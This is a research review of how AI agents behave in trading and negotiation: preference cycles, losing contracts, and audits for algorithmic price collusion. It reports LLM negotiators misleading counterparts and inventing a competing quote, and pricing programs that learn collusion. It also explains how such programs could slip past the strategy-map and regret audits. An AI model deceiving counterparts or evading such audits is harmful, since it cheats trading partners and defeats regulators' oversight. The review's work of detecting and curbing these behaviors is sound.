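The models did much worse on two other tests. In one, A and B were the same portfolio, so an unbiased model would choose each letter equally often and score 1, while a model that always chose the same letter would score 0. In the other, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both and measured how much the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other changed. If the odds change by a factor of f, the score is 2/(1 + f), so a threefold change scores 0.5.

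| Model | Chains without a cycle | Identical portfolios | Worse third option added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

A preference for one letter does no harm when the portfolios are identical. It matters when they differ but are about equally attractive.

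### Cycles, noise and presentation

A true preference cycle would persist however often the questions were repeated, reordered or reworded, and any trader who found it could exploit it. Some of the measured cycles may not be true cycles. For the Claude and OpenAI models, Buchanan and Foster had to estimate preferences from about 25 answers to each prompt. If a model chooses X over Y 55 percent of the time, a majority of 25 answers will still favour Y about three times in ten, which can make a consistent model appear to cycle. For the open models, they read the probabilities directly and averaged over both orders, so neither sampling error nor a simple preference for one letter explains those cycles.

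Noise in an agent's choices can cost it money too, but more slowly. Suppose an agent values X and Y equally but agrees to pay a fee of 1 to swap them 40 percent of the time. A trader who makes the offer ten times collects 4 on average. The agent's losses add up because the trader proposes only swaps that pay the trader. A limit on repeated offers would stop this.

Sensitivity to how options are presented looks easier to exploit. When two portfolios were equally good by a model's own estimated preferences, the open models picked the same position on the menu 42 percent of the time, whichever portfolio was there. When one portfolio offered a higher return for more risk, the figure was 14 percent. A trader who knows which position a model favours could put a swap there, charge a small fee, and then do the same with the swap back. Reasoning before answering increased the bias in all four models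 tested, and one of them switched from favouring the first position to favouring the second. An owner could protect an agent by asking it every question in both orders and trading only if the answers agree.

Wording can matter even more. Buchanan and Foster summarise each model's preferences with the formula

value = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation and β the model's aversion to risk. With the standard wording, Ministral 3 had a β of 0.0114, the highest of the twelve models. With either of two other wordings it was 0.0043. For a portfolio with a return of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 20, the formula then gives a value of 4.3 or 7.8, equivalent to a safe return of about 4.6 or 8.1 percent. A trader could use the standard wording to get the portfolio from the agent for a safe 5 percent, then use another to sell it back for a safe 8. This assumes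 that the formula also holds for safe returns, which the experiment didn't include. With the standard wording, Ministral passed the cycle test 99 percent of the time, so a good score on that test is not enough to protect an agent.

Training can remove some of these weaknesses. When Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards a chosen level of risk aversion, its score on identical portfolios rose from 0.84 to about 0.99. But the more risk-averse of the two trained versions cycled in 5 of 120 chains. Buchanan and Foster mention the money pump as a danger but didn't try to run one, and their main tests don't cover models that reason before they choose.

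### An earlier test with playing cards

Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, looked for cycles in choices between cards from Dominion, a game in which players compete to build the best deck. They drew six cards at a time and asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to choose the card they preferred from each pair. Across 50 draws, GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked whether to keep it, GPT-4 chose to remove it every time, under six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept it.

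The number of cycles exaggerates the difference between models, because one odd answer can create many. If a model ranks six cards consistently except that it prefers the worst to the best, that answer alone produces 15 cycles. A better measure is the smallest number of answers that must change to remove every cycle. Lucassen and colleagues rejected this measure because finding that number is NP-hard, but six cards have only 720 possible rankings, which a computer can check almost instantly.

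### Agreements that lose money

A negotiating agent can lose money even if its preferences contain no cycle. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew how strong demand was, but the seller didn't, and they took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment.

The agents reached agreement in 98.9 percent of cases and captured 95.4 percent of the joint profit available. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the game-theoretic equilibrium. If each extra round cost a tenth of the remaining profit, a deal in the third round would leave 81 percent of the original profit. With the discount factors in the experiment, delay destroyed 21 to 34 percent of the available profit. Liang and Xu treat this result as a stress test, and agents that exchange offers within seconds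 would normally lose much less.

The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, although the prompts contained the formulas for calculating profit. The rate was 0.6 percent for the middle tier and zero for the strongest. A trader can exploit an agent that signs such contracts simply by repeating the offer. A few lines of ordinary code would prevent this by calculating the profit before the agent signs, and Liang and Xu recommend such a check for weaker models.

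A model's strength had less effect on how the agents divided the profit. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer got 40 percent of the profit on average with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's strongest model kept only 27 percent when it sold to other companies' models.

The discount factors in the prompts had a much larger effect, accounting for 90 percent of the variation in the split that the experiment was designed to produce. In the standard theory of alternating offers, a buyer who makes the first offer gets a share of

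(1 − δₛ) / (1 − δ_b × δₛ),

where δ_b and δₛ are the buyer's and seller's discount factors and neither side has private information. With factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the buyer gets 71 percent. If its owner writes 0.95 in the prompt instead, and the seller believes it, the share rises to 83 percent. If the seller's owner also writes 0.95, it falls to 51 percent. Owners can therefore gain by making their agents more patient than they are themselves, at least until their rivals do the same.

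### One bicycle at two prices

Most bargaining experiments use imaginary goods. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their real belongings in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then negotiated on Slack without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

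Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel and honoured the trades from only one run. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These are sizeable differences given a median price of $12. One seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did.

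The owners hardly noticed the difference, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a gap that could easily be due to chance. An owner who judged deals by whether they seemed fair overall would therefore probably miss a steady loss of a few dollars per trade.

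Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices once it adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers chose. By contrast, Liang and Xu report that Vaccaro and colleagues found prompt strategy to be a central influence on the results of a much larger competition. It involved 182,812 negotiations between agents with prompts written by 286 people. Effort may explain the difference, since Anthropic's staff gave their instructions in interviews of less than ten minutes and weren't competing for the best prompt.

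### Ignorant agents and dishonest ones

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found that agents who knew the other side's limit did not push the price close to it, even though they should have been able to. The agents bargained over groceries for up to six rounds, each sending a price and a message in every round. If the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, they traded halfway between the two. In some trials both agents knew both limits, and in others one or both knew only the range in which the other's limit lay.

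If a seller of rice will accept as little as $1.60 and a buyer will pay up to $2.60, an equal split gives a price of $2.10. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both sides, the average results imply a price of about $1.89 when only the seller knew both limits, and $2.28 when only the buyer did. In all five models tested, the agent that knew both limits got the worse deal. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the uninformed agent's opening offer, which pulls the informed agent towards it.

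The informed agents also tried to mislead the other side. One seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. On a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness, informed agents scored between 1.0 and 1.3, while the uninformed ones tended slightly towards trust. But GPT-5.2, one of the models being tested, did all the scoring. The informed agents still didn't get the larger share, so current models seem bad at exploiting what they know. That may change, because training agents to maximize profit made them better bargainers and more dishonest.

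### A middleman with a bicycle

In Project Deal the bicycle's two prices came from separate runs, so nobody could buy at one and sell at the other. Suppose instead that both prices appear in a single market. Ann's agent sells her bicycle to a middleman for $38, and he sells it to Bob's agent for $65. Ann would have accepted $30, and Bob would have paid $80.

| | Gain through the middleman | Gain from a direct sale at $55 |
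|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 25 |
| Bob | 15 | 25 |
| Middleman | 27 | 0 |

Ann and Bob are both better off than if they hadn't traded, and the middleman has helped them if they would never have found each other without him. He has taken more than half of the total gain, but he hasn't pumped either agent, because neither ends up with the same goods it started with and less money.

The middleman could run a money pump if both agents worked for the same bicycle shop. Suppose he buys a bicycle from the shop's selling agent for $38 and sells it back to its buying agent for $65, leaving the shop with the same bicycle and $27 less. After ten rounds, the shop has lost $270. Each agent may still have consistent preferences, as the husband and wife with a shared bank account did.

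These experiments show some of the conditions for a money pump, including cycles in some models' choices, preferences that shift with wording, and different prices for the same item. None shows a sustained pump against a deployed agent, which would also require the agent to keep accepting the trades while its owner fails to notice the losses.

### Closing the gap

A fixed reservation price, the lowest price a seller may accept or the highest a buyer may pay, prevents the worst trades. But a middleman can still profit if the buying limit is well above the selling limit. If the shop sold for no less than $30 and bought for no more than $80, it would still lose $27 each time round. It needs to set the two limits together, so that its buying agent never pays more for a bicycle than its selling agent would accept. Ordinary code should enforce the limits, since many of the weaker models in Liang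 and Xu's experiment signed losing contracts even though they had the figures that showed the loss.

Memory of past trades would stop the loop after one round. If both of the shop's agents use the same record, the buying agent can see that the shop has just sold this bicycle for $38 and refuse to pay $65. The record has to track the bicycle as well as the customer, because the middleman could return under another name. A list of what the owner already has would help too. One participant in Project Deal ended up with a duplicate of a snowboard he already owned. But memory wouldn't help Ann, because she is selling only one bicycle.

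Ann's best protection is to compare quotes. If her agent had asked Bob's, it would have found a buyer at $65, and the middleman would have had to pay about that much too. Competition from a second middleman would also raise the price she gets. Language models don't reliably look for better offers, though. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a seller negotiated privately with several buyers whose budgets it couldn't see. Its messages were limited, so it had to choose which buyers to pursue. Leading models tended to concentrate on the highest early bidder, even though another buyer might have had more to spend.

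Liu and colleagues then trained a model with rewards based on its profit, and it learned to check with other buyers before choosing one. An owner who can't train a model could instead block every sale until the agent has offers from at least three buyers. Only offers the agent could accept should count, since a trader can invent a competing quote, as Opus 5.5 did with its soda supplier.

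## Telling collusion from competition in the record, 2007 to 2026

An owner can check its own agent's logs, but someone investigating a whole market often has only prices. Sales data, the pricing programs and records of who traded with whom allow better tests, if the investigator can get them.

### Prices that hardly move

A variance screen, one of the simplest tests, is used to find prices that change less than they should. In the market with 100 buyers, suppose the sellers' cost over five weeks is 4, 5, 4, 6 and 5. Competing sellers charge their cost, so the standard deviation of their prices is about 16 percent of the average. A cartel charges 10 every week, because that is the most buyers will pay, regardless of the sellers' cost. The cartel also has a reason to keep its price fixed, since a member that cuts its price when its costs fall may look like it is cheating.

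Stable prices can have innocent causes, such as long supply contracts, so screening for them can only help investigators decide where to look for collusion. The evidence is stronger if prices in one market suddenly become both steadier and higher while prices in similar markets don't.

Screening for collusion by looking for unusually stable prices is less reliable when programs set the prices. Many of Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners ended in a repeating price cycle, and price-resetting rules on Amazon raised prices while making them vary more. The screen would have missed both cases.

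### Recognising an Edgeworth cycle

A computer needs a definition to detect the price cycles that a person can spot on a chart. Holt, Igami and Scheidegger (2023), in *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles*, compared ten detection methods using data on all the petrol stations in Western Australia, New South Wales and Germany. They subtracted wholesale from retail prices and divided each station's record into 90-day periods. Eight research assistants then labelled periods by eye as cycling, maybe cycling or not cycling. A period counted as cycling only if everyone who examined it, usually three people, labelled it as cycling.

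Four of the methods were rules from earlier studies. They rely on the cycle's lopsided shape, with few big rises and many small cuts. One rule checks whether the median daily change is negative. A price that falls by 1 cent on six days and jumps by 6 cents on the seventh passes this test. A price that rises by 2 cents a day for three days and then falls by 2 cents a day for three days is just as regular, but its median change is zero, so the rule misses it.

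The other six methods can test for the repetition itself. Two measure how strongly the price repeats at each possible interval, which works best when every cycle takes the same time. Cycle length varies in Maskin and Tirole's model, so Holt and colleagues also fitted flexible curves and trained a neural network that processes the prices in order. Both can handle cycles of varying length. The last two methods combine the results of the others.

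Most methods, old and new, matched the assistants' labels about 90 percent of the time or more in Western Australia and 80 percent or more in New South Wales. German cycles were subtler and more varied, and three of the four older rules failed to detect them. The curves, the neural network and the two combined methods were right 71 to 80 percent of the time. By comparison, a program that never reported a cycle would have been right about 60 percent of the time, because the assistants agreed on a cycle in as much as 40 percent of the German sample.

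Even the most complex of the learned classifiers needed only a few hundred labelled periods for training, which cost a few hundred dollars. Labelling all the German data from 2014 to 2020 by hand would have taken 4,800 hours and cost $64,800.

The choice of detection method can reverse a conclusion about competition. Stations that the assistants labelled as cycling had higher margins than other stations in both Australian regions and lower margins in Germany. The four older rules and the two interval methods either failed to find the German cycles or wrongly linked them to higher margins. Earlier studies of petrol prices disagree about whether cycles go with high or low margins, and Holt and colleagues suspect that poor detection explains some of the disagreement.

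### Why a cycle proves neither competition nor collusion

The firms in Maskin and Tirole's price cycle look competitive, yet they earn about half the monopoly profit. Buyers are still better off than if the same firms had settled on a constant monopoly price, which they could also do. On Amazon, two sellers of an identical product might otherwise have charged a price close to cost, in which case the cycle leaves buyers worse off. Whether a cycle helps or hurts buyers depends on what prices would have been without it, which a chart of the cycle doesn't show.

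Investigators have uncovered price-fixing in some petrol markets with price cycles, but other markets have cycles without evidence of price-fixing. A monopolist may also alternately raise and lower its price to charge impatient buyers more than patient ones. Holt and colleagues therefore claim only to detect cycles, which can help an investigator who already suspects that a cartel is using them.

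### Auditing a seller's own records

A seller's records reveal more than its prices do, because a seller that keeps its price high to support a cartel gives up profit it could have made by undercutting. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that estimates this lost profit. The audit examines one seller at a time and does not need the program's code or the rivals' prices.

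The audit measures the seller's swap regret. Over T rounds, for a seller with cost c, this is

R(c) = max over σ of (1/T) × Σₜ [(σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ)].

Here pₜ is the price in round t, and xₜ(p) is the quantity the seller would have sold in that round at price p. The rule σ replaces each price with another, for example every price of 10 with 9. If the program draws its prices at random, the audit averages over all the prices the program might have drawn.

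Ordinary regret isn't enough to tell collusion from competition. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which one seller can recognise buyers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so it has no ordinary regret. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 each time it charged 0.66, and swap regret measures that missed gain.

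The audit works as follows:

1. In every round, the seller logs the price it charged, the quantity it sold, and the probability with which its program would have chosen each price.
2. The auditor estimates sales at every price in every round. If the program had a 10 percent chance of charging 9 and did so, the auditor multiplies its sales in that round by ten. In rounds where it charged something else, the estimate for 9 is zero. A single estimate can be far off, but the average is correct.
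3. For each price the seller used, the auditor finds the replacement that would have earned the most, and adds up the gains.
4. The auditor repeats the calculation for every cost the seller might plausibly have, and keeps the lowest regret.
5. The auditor adds a margin of error. The seller passes if the total is at most 2r, where r is a level of regret set in advance.

In the 100-buyer market, suppose the rival always charges 10, while the audited seller charges 10 in 90% of rounds and 9 in the rest. With a unit cost of 4, the audited seller earns 300 in a round at 10 and 500 in a round at 9. Charging 9 instead of 10 would have earned it 200 more in 90% of rounds, so its regret averages 180 per round, and it fails any reasonably strict test.

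### Prices the seller never tried

The 2024 audit requires a program to try every price occasionally, which rules out many competitive sellers. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement. If a seller never tries a price, the auditor assumes it would have sold as much as at the next lower price it tried. If it tried no lower price, the auditor assumes it would have sold the maximum possible.

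Suppose a seller earns 500 per round by charging 9 against a rival that charges 10. It needs to try 10 now and then, because otherwise the auditor would assume that it could have sold 100 units at that price and earned 600. That would give it a regret of 100 per round, and it would fail even though 9 is its best price. It doesn't need to try 8, because even selling to all 100 buyers at that price would earn only 400.

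The audit also needs a great deal of data. With k prices, the highest of which is scaled to 1, and a probability of at least π for each price the program uses, the audit is reliable with confidence 1 − α if

T ≥ 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k/r)² × (1/π + 1)².

For five prices, an r of 0.05, a π of 1 percent and 95 percent confidence, this comes to about 1.4 billion rounds, or 45 years at one price change per second. After a million rounds the margin of error would still be about 1.9, far above the pass mark of 0.1, so even a seller with no regret would fail.

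The formula covers the worst case, and in a simulation of a million rounds the estimated regret followed a pattern similar to the true regret. But the test includes the worst-case margin, so a seller can't ignore it. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend the audit for online markets with very frequent sales.

### Collusion without threats, and other hard cases

In the earlier example of high prices without threats, one seller charges 7 or 10 at random and its rival learns to charge 9. The rival passes the audit, because 9 is its best response. The seller that randomises earns 150 per round on average but could earn 400 by charging 8, so its regret is 250. It would still fail if the auditor assumed it had a higher cost, because its regret is at least 100 whatever its cost.

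The audit therefore catches this kind of collusion if it covers both sellers. Hartline and colleagues point out that, in general, two sellers can't both have vanishing swap regret while keeping prices above what they call the competitive outcomes. These are the correlated equilibria, in which each seller's price is its best response given what that price reveals about the others' prices. If the audit used ordinary regret instead, both sellers could pass. They construct a market in which one seller steers a learning rival to higher prices, both earn more, and neither has ordinary regret in the long run.

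Uncertainty about a seller's cost is harder to deal with. The seller that usually charged 10 had a regret of 180 at its true cost of 4. At a cost of 8, it would earn 100 per round whether it charged 9 or 10, so its regret would be zero. The seller therefore passes the audit if the auditor considers a cost of 8 plausible.

The same thing happened in a simulation with two Q-learners. They usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 and 0.55 of the most profitable competitive outcome. One seller's program was given its true cost of 0.10. The seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at that cost, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a limit of 0.006, it would fail an audit that used its true cost but pass one that accepted 0.30. Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable, and that software suppliers could be required to log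 the costs their customers enter.

The audit may also fail sellers that many economists wouldn't accuse of colluding. In the example of two shops that reprice at different speeds, the slow shop charged 6 and earned 18 while the fast one charged 5. If the fast shop had kept its price at 5, the slow one could have earned 20.25 by charging 4.50, so its regret is 2.25. But the fast shop would have responded to the cut and made it unprofitable.

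Hartline and colleagues accept this consequence because they regard outcomes that depend on anticipating rivals' reactions as collusion. But they quote an objection by the American judge Stephen Breyer, who asked how a court could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". The audit in effect imposes that order on programs. A program can follow it more easily than a manager can, but the audit still holds sellers to a stricter standard than laws that require proof of an agreement.

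### Mapping how programs react

An auditor who can run the programs can see how they would respond to prices that never came up in the market. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, propose freezing the programs and mapping their responses. Each node on the map is a state, which is a pair of last-round prices, and an arrow leads from it to the pair the programs would charge next. The arrows from any state eventually lead to a loop, which may be a single state that leads back to itself.

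With two sellers and three prices (low, middle and high), there are nine states, one for each pair of prices. Two competitive programs may charge the low price whatever happened before, so every state leads straight to "both low". Two colluding programs may instead charge the high price after "both high" or "both low", and the low price after any other combination. The other seven states then lead to "both high" only after one round in "both low", the punishment state.

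| | Competitive pair | Colluding pair |
|---|---|---|
| States with an arrow into the final loop | 9 | 2 |
| States whose route passes through the busiest state outside the loop | 1 | 8 |
| Average number of rounds to reach the loop | 0.89 | 1.67 |

These counts use only the shape of the map, so the auditor doesn't need to estimate demand or know the competitive price. Eschenbaum and Meylahn chose their measures by studying all 101 equilibria of the three-price market. They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' market, with 15 prices and discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. The table gives each measure's correlation with the profit gain in these runs and in two further tests.

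| Programs | Traffic through the busiest state | Arrows into the loop | Average rounds to the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 equilibria | +0.94 | −0.83 | +0.87 |
| 1,800 pairs of Q-learners | +0.67 | −0.67 | +0.57 |
| 600 pairs trained with another algorithm | +0.66 | −0.41 | +0.55 |
| 500 trained pairs and 500 re-matched pairs | +0.69 | −0.60 | +0.18 |

A correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in profit gain unexplained, so the measures can't determine whether a particular pair is colluding. But the relationship also holds among equally patient programs. Among pairs with a discount factor of 0.95, the correlation for the busiest state was 0.73. In the most collusive of these pairs, those with profit gains above 0.8, typically 223 of a possible 224 routes passed through one state.

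The share of states that lead to the main loop was much less informative among the 1,800 pairs, with a correlation of 0.14. This fits Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's finding that a return to high prices from every state is weak evidence of cooperation.

### How a program could pass the map test

The map test misses the simplest punishment rule, which charges a high price until someone undercuts and a low price forever after. Under this rule, most states lead to the low price, and the high price forms a small separate loop that the measures leave out. Of the 28 equilibria that Eschenbaum and Meylahn class as competitive, 27 contain such a loop. Q-learners rarely learned such rules, but a programmer could write one in a few lines of code.

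Two programs that always charge 10 would also pass, since every arrow leads straight to the final loop, as it does for competitive programs. An auditor who can query the programs should also check their prices, which would be easy to read. Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose the map only as a screen to use alongside market evidence, and they give no cut-off for a suspicious score.

The map also grows quickly. If n sellers choose from m prices and remember l rounds, there are mⁿˡ states. Two sellers with 15 prices and a memory of one round have 225 states, but three sellers with a memory of two rounds have more than 11 million. The method assumes that a program always gives the same answer in the same state, but many pricing programs keep learning or choose at random. A language model's stated reasoning is not sufficient evidence either.

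### Loops in transaction records

Transaction records can reveal wash trades and circular trades, which leave everyone where they started. To find them, an investigator draws each account as a node and each sale as an arrow from seller to buyer, marked with its time, quantity and price, then looks for loops. The search for arbitrage also involved finding loops, but the nodes were goods instead of accounts.

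The order of the sales matters. If A sells 100 shares to B at 9:00, B sells 100 to C at 9:20, and C sells 100 to A at 9:45, the same 100 shares may have returned to A, and the market has recorded 300 shares of trading. If B had sold to C at 8:30, before buying from A, the same shares could not have made the full loop. The investigator also sets a time limit, such as a day, because over several years almost any two active traders will be part of some loop.

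A program can quickly check whether a particular sale starts a loop. It goes through the later sales in chronological order, up to the time limit, and marks every account the shares could have reached. If the shares could have returned to the first seller, there is a loop.

Listing every loop can be impractical because their number can grow exponentially. Suppose A sells to three accounts, each of which sells to the same three others, and so on for 40 stages, until the last three sell back to A. There are only 121 accounts and 357 sales, but about 12 quintillion loops. Listing them at a billion a second would take almost 400 years. A short time limit and a cap on the number of sales per loop greatly reduce the work. An investigator can also find the accounts that belong to at least one loop, without listing the loops, and examine those accounts more closely.

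A loop can be innocent. For example, a dealer may sell shares to a customer in the morning and buy them back in the afternoon. A loop is more suspicious if prices are far from the market level, the traders have a hidden common owner, or their debts cancel out. The roasters' inflated coffee trade in CoffeeBench would have stood out for its price. Their later sales to each other at permitted prices might not have stood out, but a search for loops could have found any coffee they sold back and forth.

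### Training programs not to retaliate

Regulators could also try to prevent retaliation instead of looking for it afterwards. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, propose a change to training called CURB. It penalises a program for treating a rival differently after the rival undercuts:

training reward = profit − λ × D

D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the program's price probabilities after an undercut and its probabilities otherwise, and the penalty is λ times D. Suppose a program normally charges 10 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1, but after an undercut it charges 10 with probability 0.2 and 5 with probability 0.8. Then D is (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7. With a λ of 0.2, the penalty is 0.14 per round, which is large in Calvano and colleagues' market, where each seller earns about 0.34 at the monopoly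 price.

The penalty doesn't affect two programs that always charge the monopoly price, because neither reacts to anything. CURB therefore also feeds each program invented experiences in which it undercuts its rival and the rival doesn't retaliate, so that undercutting looks more profitable.

In Calvano and colleagues' market, the average profit gain was 0.88 without CURB and 0.003 with CURB at a λ of 0.2. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the invented experiences alone hardly at all. The penalty's partial effect is some evidence that the programs' reactions help keep prices high, a point on which researchers disagree. CURB also worked with programs that use neural networks and with three sellers, though with three sellers it needed a λ of 0.5 to bring the profit gain close to zero.

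Sivachandran and Paleja prove that, with two sellers and a large enough penalty λ, programs can't settle on an equilibrium that depends on punishment. The proof requires λ to exceed the gap between the highest and lowest possible profit, which is about a third in this market, so it doesn't guarantee the success found experimentally with a λ of 0.2. The theorem also doesn't rule out high prices that need no punishment.

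The simulated market also makes CURB look safer than it may be. Cost and demand never change there, so a competitive program has no reason to react to its rival. In a real market, a rival often cuts its price because its costs have fallen or buyers have become scarce, and competition works only if other firms follow. CURB's penalty for responding to price cuts could discourage them from following. Firms would also have little reason to adopt CURB, since it removes nearly all of their extra profit. A regulator would have to require it and verify that each firm had trained the program it was using with CURB.
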